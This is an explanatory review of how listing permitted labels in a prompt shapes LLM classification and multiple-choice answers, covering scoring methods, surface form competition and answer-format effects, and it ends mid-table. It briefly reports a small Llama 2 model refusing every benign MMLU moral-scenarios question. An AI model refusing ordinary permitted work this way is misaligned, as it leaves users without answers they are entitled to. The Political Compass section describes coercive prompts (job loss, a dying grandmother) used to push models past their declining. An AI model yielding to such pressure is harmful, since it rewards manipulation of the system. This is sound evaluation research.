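# Label-set leakage: how listing the permitted categories in a prompt shapes what language models answer

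## What a closed list of labels is

Large language models can sort texts into categories without being trained for the specific task. The user writes an instruction, pastes in the text and usually lists the categories the model may choose from. People use this method to route customer messages and screen medical articles, and a model that takes a multiple-choice test or answers a survey chooses from a similar list. The list makes the task clearer, but it also changes which answer the model gives, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the text.

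*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) presents BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service queries sorted into 77 categories. One query is "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" If a bank sent this to a model and asked "What is this about?", the model might reply "using a card again after finding it". Now suppose the bank adds a list of five permitted categories: card lost, link to existing card, card not working, activate my card, pending card payment. The earlier reply is no longer allowed. The model might choose "activate my card", which is close to that reply, or "card lost", which shares two words with the message. (These replies are invented, but the categories come from the dataset.) The dataset counts "link to existing card" as correct, a phrase few people would come up with unprompted.

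The prompt is everything the bank sends: the question, the message and the categories. A label is the word, phrase or symbol that stands for a category, and a closed list is the complete set of permitted labels, written out in the prompt. The gold label, here "Link to existing card", is the one that counts as correct, usually because human annotators chose it. Gold labels can be wrong. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories partly overlap, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions published criticism of the accuracy of some BANKING77 labels.

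A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Chat products usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Experimenters often prefer greedy decoding because the same prompt should then give the same answer every time.

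Closed lists can be long. A prompt template in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), built for a multilingual version of the banking task, contains the number of intents, the full list of them, and instructions for the model to explain its reasoning and then give "the exact intent label from the list".

### Label-set leakage

Label-set leakage is the influence of the list of permitted labels on a model's answer, beyond what the input text and the question warrant. Experimenters can measure it by comparing the model's answers with and without the list, or under two equivalent versions of the list. The phrase is not a settled technical term, and researchers mostly study the parts separately, under names such as selection bias and positional bias.

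"Equivalent" needs some care. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, define the task as a function F that takes a text x and a set of labels T and returns one member of the set:

t̂ = F(x, T), where t̂ ∈ T

They require that the result stay the same whatever the order of the labels. They also point out that the best category for a text often depends on the alternatives. Both seem right. Shuffling the five labels changes neither the message nor the choice, but deleting "link to existing card" makes "activate my card" a fairly reasonable answer to the customer who found her card. So the answer may depend on T as a set but not on the particular string used to write T down, which is a problem because a language model receives the string.

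Several better-known problems have similar names. One is label leakage, where the input text gives away the correct answer. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. Their task was to predict which sections of the Indian Penal Code apply to a court case, and some case descriptions named the sections. One recorded an offence under Sections 498A, 506B and 324, and 498A and 324 were among the gold labels. To prevent this, they masked every number in the text. A closed list does not give the answer away like this, because it shows the right label among wrong ones without marking which is right.

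Test-set contamination happens before prompting, when answers from a test get into a model's training data. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) write that advance exposure to the possible labels may be harmless if the labels mean little without the input, as with 0 and 1 or positive and negative. If the labels carry information of their own, the exposure counts as contamination. They are discussing training data, but the distinction also applies to prompts. A list that reads "0, 1" gives a model almost no information, whereas a list of 77 banking intents roughly describes the bank's help desk.

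Semantic leakage occurs when an unrelated word in the prompt influences the output. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got "school bus driver". To measure the effect, they paired each of 109 test prompts with a control prompt that lacked the unrelated word, and counted how often the test output was closer in meaning to that word than the control output was. Without leakage, the figure should be about 50%. All 13 models exceeded that, and GPT-4o reached 77% on one measure of similarity.

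Comparing answers with and without a list follows the same design, but the result is harder to interpret because a list of labels should affect the answer, whereas a man's liking for yellow should not affect what job the model gives him. A difference from the control therefore does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

### Informing, restricting and biasing

Part of the difference is that the labels clarify the question. "What is this about?" could be answered with a topic, a product or a degree of urgency. The five labels show that the bank wants the customer's purpose, and in how much detail. Jurafsky and Martin state as a general rule that prompts which specify the possible answers lead to better performance.

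A list of labels gives a model limited information, because a label's name does not show how annotators applied it. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models, which turn a text into a vector of numbers so that a program can find its nearest neighbours. On eight classification tasks, the best embedding model scored 90.8 and the best language model 85.2. The gap was wider on BANKING77 and on another task, which has 60 intents. The embedding models had labelled training examples to compare against, while the language models had only a prompt, and El Assadi and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference.

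A list also restricts the model's answers, usually on purpose. The bank's software may have five queues and no way to handle a sixth answer. Restriction does harm when no label fits and the prompt imposes a forced choice, an instruction to pick one listed option with no room to refuse, qualify or answer in other words. A customer asking about mortgage rates then ends up in one of the card queues. The obvious fix is to add an escape option, such as "other" or "none of the above", though the model still has to choose it when nothing else fits.

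The third effect is bias among the permitted labels. A model may favour a label because it comes first in the list, or because its wording is common or echoes the message. In the bank's task, the position of "card lost" in the list has no bearing on whether it is the right answer. Information is welcome and restriction is often necessary, but this kind of bias is always a fault, even when it raises the score. If a model favours "card lost" and most messages in the test set concern lost cards, its accuracy will overstate its ability to classify messages. Comparing accuracy with and without the list therefore cannot separate the effects of information, restriction and bias.

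### Two ways of reading an answer

Results about closed lists also depend on how the experimenter gets from a model's output to a label.

One way is to let the model write and then search its text for a label. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, did this in one of their experiments. They asked models whether an article belonged in a medical review and looked for "yes" or "no" in the answer. If neither appeared, they recorded "no", the more common class. They needed this rule for at most 0.03% of answers with any combination of prompt and dataset. In one case, a model weighed the evidence and concluded "Maybe". An output that matches none of the permitted labels is an out-of-list answer. Constrained decoding can prevent such answers by blocking every token that could not lead to a permitted label.

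The other way is to ignore what the model writes and look at the probabilities of the label tokens at the point where the answer should begin. Whole phrases are awkward here: "card lost" and "card not working" start with the same word, so the first token may not tell them apart. Experimenters therefore often attach an identifier to each option, such as A, B or 1, 2. In *System1-Arena* (2026), for instance, the prompt asks for the label alone, and the score comes from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The usual next step is to divide each label's probability by the total for all the labels:

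p(label i) = P(i) / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(K)]

Suppose that after the card message the letters A to E have probabilities 0.02, 0.30, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.01, so the probability mass on the list is 0.40. Dividing each by 0.40 raises B ("link to existing card") to 0.75, which looks like a confident answer. But the other 0.60 is outside the list. If the word "The" has 0.45 of the total, greedy decoding would start with "The" and might go on: "The customer wants to activate her card, so D." The same model and prompt would then give B when only the listed letters are compared, and D when the model writes out its answer.

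Probabilities show how strongly a model leans towards a label, and they let the user demand more certainty before accepting a label with serious consequences. Among the methods that Proboszcz and Cichosz compared, first-token probabilities gave the best estimates of how likely each class was. But token probabilities can be hard to get. Proboszcz and Cichosz describe GPT-4.1 as OpenAI's last series, at the time of writing, to offer them through its programming interface. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, too few for 77 intents, and warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment.

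Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put multiple-choice questions to six models, shuffled the options ten times, and measured how often the option letter most probable as the first token differed from the choice in the written answer. On survey questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smallest model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first token. Part of this gap came from refusals. The model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, but the first-token method still extracted a letter. When the sample answer in the prompt was "C", the largest model's first-token reading was C about 85% of the time, though its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for another small model, Gemma 7B, which scored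 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text.

These are old and mostly small models, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for current ones. The mechanism still exists, though. A model that reasons before it answers does not begin its output with a label, so *System1-Arena* reads the probabilities for one such model, GPT-OSS, only after the reasoning message.

An experimenter who checks the right position can still look up the wrong token. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images, 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a leading space. One scoring rule compared lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, two tokens that the model never produced. On the hardest third of the questions, this rule gave an F1 score (a combined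 measure of false alarms and misses) of 76.1, while a rule that covered all the spellings gave 82.2 from the same answers.

How to combine the spellings is a smaller choice, but still a choice. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and so on. Jayakumar and Thilak take the largest, because that matches greedy decoding. If "Yes" has 0.30, "yes" 0.05 and "No" 0.32, adding gives yes and taking the largest gives no. (Synonyms divide probability as well, a problem known as surface form competition.)

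Scoring the written text can also give wrong results. With another model, InstructBLIP, Jayakumar and Thilak's text search picked up a "yes" from the wrong place and scored the model as if it had answered yes to everything, while token probabilities gave F1 scores between 82 and 88.

### What experimenters change

Experiments on closed lists differ mainly in what they do to the list. The card message can serve for all of them.

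| Change | Example | What a sound classifier would do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the list | Ask only "What is this about?" | Give an answer with much the same meaning |
| Remove the right label | Delete "link to existing card" | Say that nothing fits, if the prompt allows it |
| Reword a label | Replace "card lost" with "missing card" | Keep the same category |
| Redefine a label | Keep the name "card lost" but define it to include cards found again | Follow the definition |
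| Reorder the labels | Move "link to existing card" to the end | Keep the same category |

Withholding the list changes information, restriction and bias together. Someone must also decide which label each free answer corresponds to, and that decision may account for part of any difference. Reordering is much cleaner because the categories and their meanings stay fixed. The experimenter can report a flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted category changes when only the presentation of the list changes. This needs no gold labels, because if the model moves the customer with the found card to a different queue when the labels change places, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Rewording lies in between, since two phrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, and a model that treats "card lost" and "missing card" differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

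## How listing the labels changes probabilities and accuracy

"Card lost" and "missing card" mean nearly the same thing, but a language model gives each phrase its own probability. A model that has not seen the permitted labels may put most of its probability on wordings that are not among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, in which different phrases for one idea compete for a fixed total of probability. Its example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. "Bathtub" is a more natural answer than "whirlpool bath", so it takes most of the probability that the model gives to baths. "Puddle" may then get more probability than "whirlpool bath", even though baths have more in total.

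In a made-up example, an experimenter gives a model a film review, adds the words "The review is" and looks up the probabilities of the next word. "Great" has 0.30, "good" 0.20, "positive" 0.10, "negative" 0.12 and "bad" 0.08, and unrelated words share the remaining 0.20. The favourable words total 0.60 and the unfavourable ones 0.20. But if the permitted labels are "positive" and "negative", the experimenter compares only 0.10 with 0.12 and records the review as negative.

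Rescaling the two labels' probabilities to sum to one gives 0.45 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative". The error remains because dividing both probabilities by the same total cannot change which is larger.

### Dividing each label by its own baseline

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each label's probability by a separate number, which is the probability of that label after a short text that suits the task but leaves out the input:

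score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Here y is the label, x is the full prompt and x_domain is the short text. For CommonsenseQA, the set of everyday questions that contains the bath example, the short text is "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the score is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or domain conditional PMI. It measures how much more likely a label becomes once the model has the input. (Calibration, a related correction, also uses an estimate of how strongly a model favours each label beforehand.)

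Suppose that after "The review is", with no review, "positive" has probability 0.02 and "negative" 0.04. Dividing each label's probability in the full prompt by this baseline gives 0.10/0.02 = 5 for "positive" and 0.12/0.04 = 3 for "negative", so the correct label scores higher. If both baselines were 0.03, the scores would be 3.3 and 4, and "negative" would score higher, as it does without the division. The method doesn't measure the probability that goes to synonyms, but it works when a label that loses probability to them in the full prompt also loses it in the short text.

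Holtzman and colleagues tested the score, which penalises common phrases, on 13 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It gave the best or joint best result on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 63.6% to 71.4% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. It fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, another set of science questions, because many of the right answers there are stock phrases.

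It is less certain that the gains come from removing competition. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. In the original, a model compares "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after each of the two reasons, so competition from synonyms should not affect the comparison. This worked as they hoped in one example, where changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability of the original ending from about −16 to −20 but left the reversed score at about −12. Over the whole dataset, however, plain probability did better on the reversed questions for only four of the eight models, and the largest GPT-3 dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may account for some of this, but the experiment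 supports the explanation less strongly than Holtzman and colleagues suggest.

The score also rates each option on its own, as they acknowledge, so it cannot properly handle an answer such as "all of the above", which requires the model to see the list.

### Probability mass on the list

Writing the options in the prompt is a more direct remedy. With "whirlpool bath" in front of it, a model has less reason to write "bathtub". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured how well this works by adding up the probabilities of all the listed answers:

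mass on the list = P(label 1 | x) + P(label 2 | x) + … + P(label K | x)

The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. No label may be the beginning of another, because the sum of the labels' probabilities would then count some outputs twice.

Without the list, the mass on the labels in the film example is 0.22. The other 0.78 is an upper limit on surface form competition, since part of it belongs to synonyms and part to unrelated words. The experimenter can calculate this limit without listing every synonym. If the probability outside the labels is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, competition cannot have changed the model's choice. In the film example the gap is only 0.02, so competition can't be ruled out.

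Now suppose the experimenter adds "Answer positive or negative" to the prompt. Either of these invented outcomes would raise the mass to 0.90:

| Prompt | "positive" | "negative" | Mass on the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| With list, good outcome | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| With list, bad outcome | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Both outcomes pass the test because only 0.10 of the probability lies outside the list. In the bad outcome, "negative" would still rank first even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "positive" and were counted toward it. The list has prevented competition from unlisted words from changing the answer, but the answer is still wrong. Probability mass is summed over all the listed labels, while accuracy depends on which of them has the highest probability. If listing the labels multiplied each one's probability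 by the same factor, accuracy would not change.

Adding a label to the list can change the relative odds of the labels already on it. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) took customer messages with two plausible intents, the right one and its strongest rival, and added a third option. They averaged over orderings so that position favored neither of the original two. When Qwen3.5-4B-Base read the options in its prompt, the odds between the original two typically changed by a factor of two to three. With a model that rates each option separately, they changed by at most about 3%.

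Jev, a commercial classification model and the main subject of that experiment, fell between the two. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted Jev's odds by about 20 to 25%. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated these shifts but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing the options with each other therefore seems to help a model choose, but also to let irrelevant options affect the result. However, Rajput and colleagues compared different lists with each other, not a list with no list.

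### Seeing the options and seeing the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the effect of the options from the effect of the question by giving models prompts that contained neither, only the options, only the question, or both. On MMLU, adding the options raised the average total probability on the answer options from 0% to 67.2%, but raised accuracy only from 24.2% to 30.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Adding the question as well raised the probability by a further 3.0 points and accuracy by a further 11.9 points. The options mainly affected which strings were likely at all, while the question affected which of them ranked first.

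They ran a larger comparison with six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. Three were base models, which have learned only to predict the next token: OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci. The others, davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003, had further training, mostly in following instructions. Each model saw the bare question, the question with its options written out in a sentence, or the question with lettered options. The prompts also contained between zero and eight solved examples. These are the results on MMLU with one example, with accuracy first and the mass on the list in brackets, both in per cent:

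| Model | Question only | Options in a sentence | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9 (2.5) | 30.8 (71.4) | 27.3 (97.9) |
| curie | 34.2 (2.6) | 31.2 (57.9) | 26.4 (98.5) |
| davinci | 38.5 (4.4) | 38.1 (80.1) | 41.2 (98.7) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 (3.4) | 38.6 (85.2) | 40.1 (97.6) |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 (3.4) | 52.9 (92.9) | 54.3 (99.4) |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 (4.9) | 64.4 (95.0) | 65.3 (99.9) |

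The probability mass on the options rises steeply in every row. Accuracy rises by 18 to 20 points for the last two models, barely changes for the two in the middle, and falls for OPT 30B and curie. The fall is much larger on CommonsenseQA, where OPT 30B went from 57.4% with the bare question to 35.4% with the options in a sentence and 18.4% with letters, compared with 20% for guessing. Surface form competition cannot explain most of this, because with eight examples and lettered options, the test ruled it out for 78.2% of the questions, yet accuracy was only 20.8%.

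Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a bare question suits base models because it most resembles ordinary text prediction. In the lettered format, the experimenter also scores a letter instead of the answer's words, so a model that cannot match letters to options will do badly even if it can answer the bare question correctly. Comparing the bare question with the sentence format is fairer because the scored words stay the same. But this comparison still does not isolate the effect of listing the options, because the sentence format also adds phrases such as "The correct answer is".

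Domain conditional PMI works poorly when the prompt lists the options. It raised OPT 30B's accuracy on OpenbookQA from 29.2% to 55.6% when the prompt had no options or examples, but lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 63.8% to 54.0% when the prompt included lettered options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the options out and applying PMI for base models, and showing lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

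That advice rests on models from 2022 and earlier. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 22 newer models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families and found that the effect depended heavily on the type of task. Lettered options raised average accuracy by 23.5 to 36.3 points on five sets of knowledge and commonsense questions, including MMLU, where it rose from 40.1% to 63.6%. On three text-completion tasks, they lowered it by 7.5 to 36.4 points. The largest drop was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, where accuracy fell from 70.8% without the options to 34.4% with them.

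Some of this is expected, because a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the options, while the first half of a sentence about a man and his toaster is already a good prompt. But Lee and colleagues also switched from scoring whole answers to scoring letters, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the change comes from seeing the options.

The options alone can sometimes reveal the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' models scored only about five points above chance without the question, but Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, got much higher scores from some recent models on a Ukrainian examination for judges. In one item, a wrong option refers to "various everyday transactions" where the law uses "minor", so a model that has memorized the law can reject that option without seeing the question. Ovcharov removed the items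 that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options, which reduced its score on the rest to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining items right without the questions. However, 14 of the 18 models that Ovcharov tested stayed within 3.1 points of chance after a correction for their preference for certain answer positions.

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) proposes scoring how far the question shifts the probabilities of the options, to deal with cases where the options themselves can reveal the answer. A fixed list such as "positive, negative" at least avoids this problem, because it is the same for every review and so cannot reveal which label a particular review should get.

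### Minimal prompts and instruction prompts

Language models have a reputation for prompt sensitivity, meaning that small changes in wording produce large changes in accuracy. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of this sensitivity comes from prompts that state neither the task nor the labels.

The study tested five base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, and the instruction-tuned version of each. Three of the seven datasets are for text classification: SST-2 (two sentiments), AG News (four news topics) and ISEAR (seven emotions). The other four are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

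Each dataset had ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts. A minimal prompt for SST-2 is the review followed by "In summary, the film was". An instruction prompt tells the model to classify the sentiment and adds "Choose one of the following: negative; positive". Answers were scored both by label-token probabilities and by a text search, which had to find exactly one label.

The clearest improvement was on the multiple-choice tests. When Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the ten minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across the ten instruction prompts. Average accuracy rose by just 3%.

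On text classification, instruction prompts often gave higher and steadier accuracy. But LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B did worse with them on all three datasets, sometimes with more variation between prompts. Pecher and colleagues suspect that small or old models struggle with longer instructions. Instruction tuning, solved examples or calibration removed most of these disadvantages.

AG News was the exception. Every model did worse there with the instruction prompts, and the minimal prompts kept their advantage even after the other improvements. Pecher and colleagues offer no firm explanation beyond some peculiarity of the dataset. Perhaps listing the labels added little because "business" and "sports" are already natural ways to finish "This topic is about". In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 had already reached 75.4% on AG News without a list or any correction for competition.

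In generated text, the minimal prompts often scored below chance. These scores exaggerate the failure, because a base model given half a sentence about a film will continue writing about the film, and the text search counts any output without a recognisable label as wrong.

The models were very unlikely to write the labels on their own. With minimal prompts, LLaMA-3.1-8B assigned label tokens probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. The instruction prompts raised these considerably. A model can still classify accurately when label probabilities are low, because its answer depends only on how the labels rank by probability. LLaMA-3.2-3B did so on SST-2, so Pecher and colleagues go too far when they describe choices between such tiny numbers as more or less random.

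Prompts with higher label probabilities tended to have higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.84 for both OPT 30B and curie. Label probability is therefore a useful warning sign when an experimenter is choosing between prompts for a given model, but it can't replace checking accuracy. A clear statement of the task could also raise both label probability and accuracy without either causing the other.

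Pecher and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. They recorded these for every layer and trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the right label from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, whatever the model writes. On the multiple-choice tests, the probes were about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, and their accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt. The gap was small on SST-2 and AG News and larger on ISEAR.

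The multiple-choice result suggests that a poor prompt can impair how a model processes a question, as well as how it words the answer. On AG News, however, the information was present with either kind of prompt, so the poorer answers may have arisen late, when the model turned a topic into one of four words. But finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. The choice of probe also matters, since a simpler linear probe fell below chance in the later layers.

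### What the list alone contributes

The multiple-choice results are the best evidence for Pecher and colleagues' claim, but they show almost nothing about the effect of listing the answer options, because both kinds of prompt listed them. The instruction prompts added an order to reply with a single letter, and nearly all of them ended with "Answer:". The minimal prompts ended in various ways, including "I think it is" and "Everything points to". Those endings make different next tokens likely, which matters a lot when the experimenter reads only the next token.

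For text classification, the instruction prompts added the task and the labels at the same time. They also moved the text from the beginning to the end, and often told the model to use no other words. The instruction prompts were also less varied than the minimal ones. All ten instruction prompts for SST-2 end with "Sentiment:" and word the same request slightly differently, while the minimal ones range from "my emotional stance is" to "All in all, the film was". Such similar prompts should give steadier results whether or not they list the labels. Separating these effects would require two more kinds of prompt, one that states the task without the labels and one that lists the labels without the task, with the same ending on every prompt.

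The scoring method may also account for some of the sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, where every template listed the options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored answers by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. So scores can be unstable even when the prompt contains the full list.

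Stable averages can hide changes in individual answers, though. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict of right or wrong for only 52% of the questions. On ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found large effects with well-specified prompts. Their claim that unstated tasks and labels account for a significant part of prompt sensitivity is plausible, but their experiments cannot show how large that part is or how much of it is due to the labels.

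Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, come closer to isolating the effect of the list. They took a large collection of tasks with written definitions, deleted only the sentences that list the labels, and retrained and tested models on the shortened definitions. They scored the models with Rouge-L, which measures overlap between the output and the reference answer. For T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, the score on classification tasks fell from 70.8 to 60.5. Deleting all the information about labels, including what each one meant, lowered it to 55.3, about the same as having no definition. Replacing the definition with a short form that gave the type of task and the list of labels produced 73.4, slightly better than the full definition.

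These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. T5-XL's score on free-text tasks also fell, from 41.2 to 36.1, although those tasks had no labels to delete. Training on vaguer instructions seems to have made the model worse in general, so perhaps half of the ten-point loss has little to do with the missing list. The smaller T5-Large lost only about two points on classification.

Solved examples can also reveal the labels. Each definition in Yin and colleagues' experiment came with two examples, so their models nearly always had some information about the labels. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity*, the most reliable way to improve the minimal prompts was to add two examples per class, which also shows the model every label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) shows that seeing the labels helps even when the examples are wrong. The experimenters gave the example texts random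 labels, taken either from the real label set or from unrelated English words. For models that predict the label from the text, performance was 5 to 16 percentage points lower with the unrelated words than with the real labels. The labels were assigned at random in both versions, so the difference comes from seeing the right set of words.

Part of the accuracy gain from listing the labels may come from putting answers the model would have given anyway into the accepted form. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the gain from adding examples to a prompt into three parts: answers that move from outside the label set into it, answers that had the right idea but needed the right format, and valid labels that change from wrong to right. Only the last part reflects better judgement between the categories. The same breakdown would work for comparing prompts with and without a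 label list.

Adding labels to a prompt that already contains the relevant ones does not always improve accuracy. *MYOPIA* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o classified images through a series of increasingly narrow choices, with only the current options in each prompt. Adding the dataset's full list of classes changed the accuracy of the individual choices by +1.0, −5.3, −1.4 and +0.1 points on four datasets. The samples were too small to detect effects of a few points.

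How much a list helps also depends on whether the same set of labels appeared in the model's training. When Yin and colleagues removed the list, scores barely changed for label sets that had appeared in training (+0.12 points), but fell by 15.85 points for those that had not. Current models have far broader training, so fewer label sets will be new to them. Still, if the pattern holds, a bank with 77 intents of its own has much more to gain from listing them than a researcher sorting film reviews into "positive" and "negative".

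## Opinion questions asked with and without answer options

Opinion questions, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, have no gold label, so researchers have to ask the same question in several formats and compare the answers to measure the effect of answer options. If a model agrees with a proposition when it picks from a list but disagrees when it writes a paragraph, at least one answer depended on the format.

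### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their scores place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that had given the test to language models and found that 10 of them pressed the model to pick one of the four options.

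Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without that pressure. They showed the models each proposition with the four options, and counted an answer as valid if it chose exactly one. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The Llama 2 chat models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions, and two versions of Mistral 7B did so for 71.0% and 75.8%.

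The next experiment added four increasingly forceful instructions. The first was "Only answer with the label", and the second also told the model that it had to pick an option. The third warned that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. The older Mistral gave 100% valid answers with every instruction, and the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6%. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with the threats. GPT-4 hardly ever gave a valid answer with any of them. The wording of the instruction to choose therefore partly determines which models a study can include.

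Few invalid answers were flat refusals. Two annotators read 100 of them and found that only 6% refused to answer, while 95% stressed that the model cannot hold opinions and 63% argued both sides. They also found that 22% argued for one side, so the scoring rule discarded some answers with a recognisable lean.

Röttger and colleagues then removed the answer options for the two most compliant models, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5. In ten prompts, they asked for a blog post, an opinion piece, a podcast appearance and so on, still with a "clear stance". GPT-4 sorted the responses into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, most of the multiple-choice prompts had produced agreement, but most of the free-text prompts produced disagreement. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement.

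Every change was from agreement to disagreement, so a general habit of agreeing with listed propositions, or of disagreeing in essays, could explain the result even if the models held no political opinions. Röttger and colleagues report that about two thirds of the changes on the economic scale moved the models to the right, and that most changes on the social scale moved them towards libertarian positions. But disagreeing with a left-wing proposition counts as a move to the right, so the direction of the shift may depend mostly on which propositions the models had agreed with before.

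Rewording the question also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 propositions with the options and 13 without them. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 with the options and 10 without them. The evidence for the effect of the format is still stronger, because a proposition counted towards it only if the answers to most of the prompts changed sides, whereas a single stray answer was enough for a contradiction.

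However, the free-text prompts removed the options and also replaced a direct question with a writing task, and a blogger may well argue a position that a survey respondent would not.

### Gender bias in three formats

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, changed the questions less between answer formats. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with multiple choice, agreement scales and free text. Their questions included 360 from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and 158 from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions put to Americans. They varied the order of the options, used scales with two to ten points, and asked for free text with and without reasoning. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

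The BBQ questions, unlike the opinion items, have correct answers. Half come with a passage that gives the answer, and for the other half the correct answer is that nobody can tell. One passage describes a girl who finds a maths class too easy and a boy who is scared of failing because maths is too hard. The question is "Who is bad at math?", and the benchmark's correct answer is the boy.

| Model | Listed options | Agreement that the boy is bad at maths (1 to 5) | Free text |
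|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | Undetermined | 1 | The boy |
| Llama 8B | The girl | 3 | Neither of them |
| Mistral 7B | The boy | 2 | The passage does not directly show that he is |

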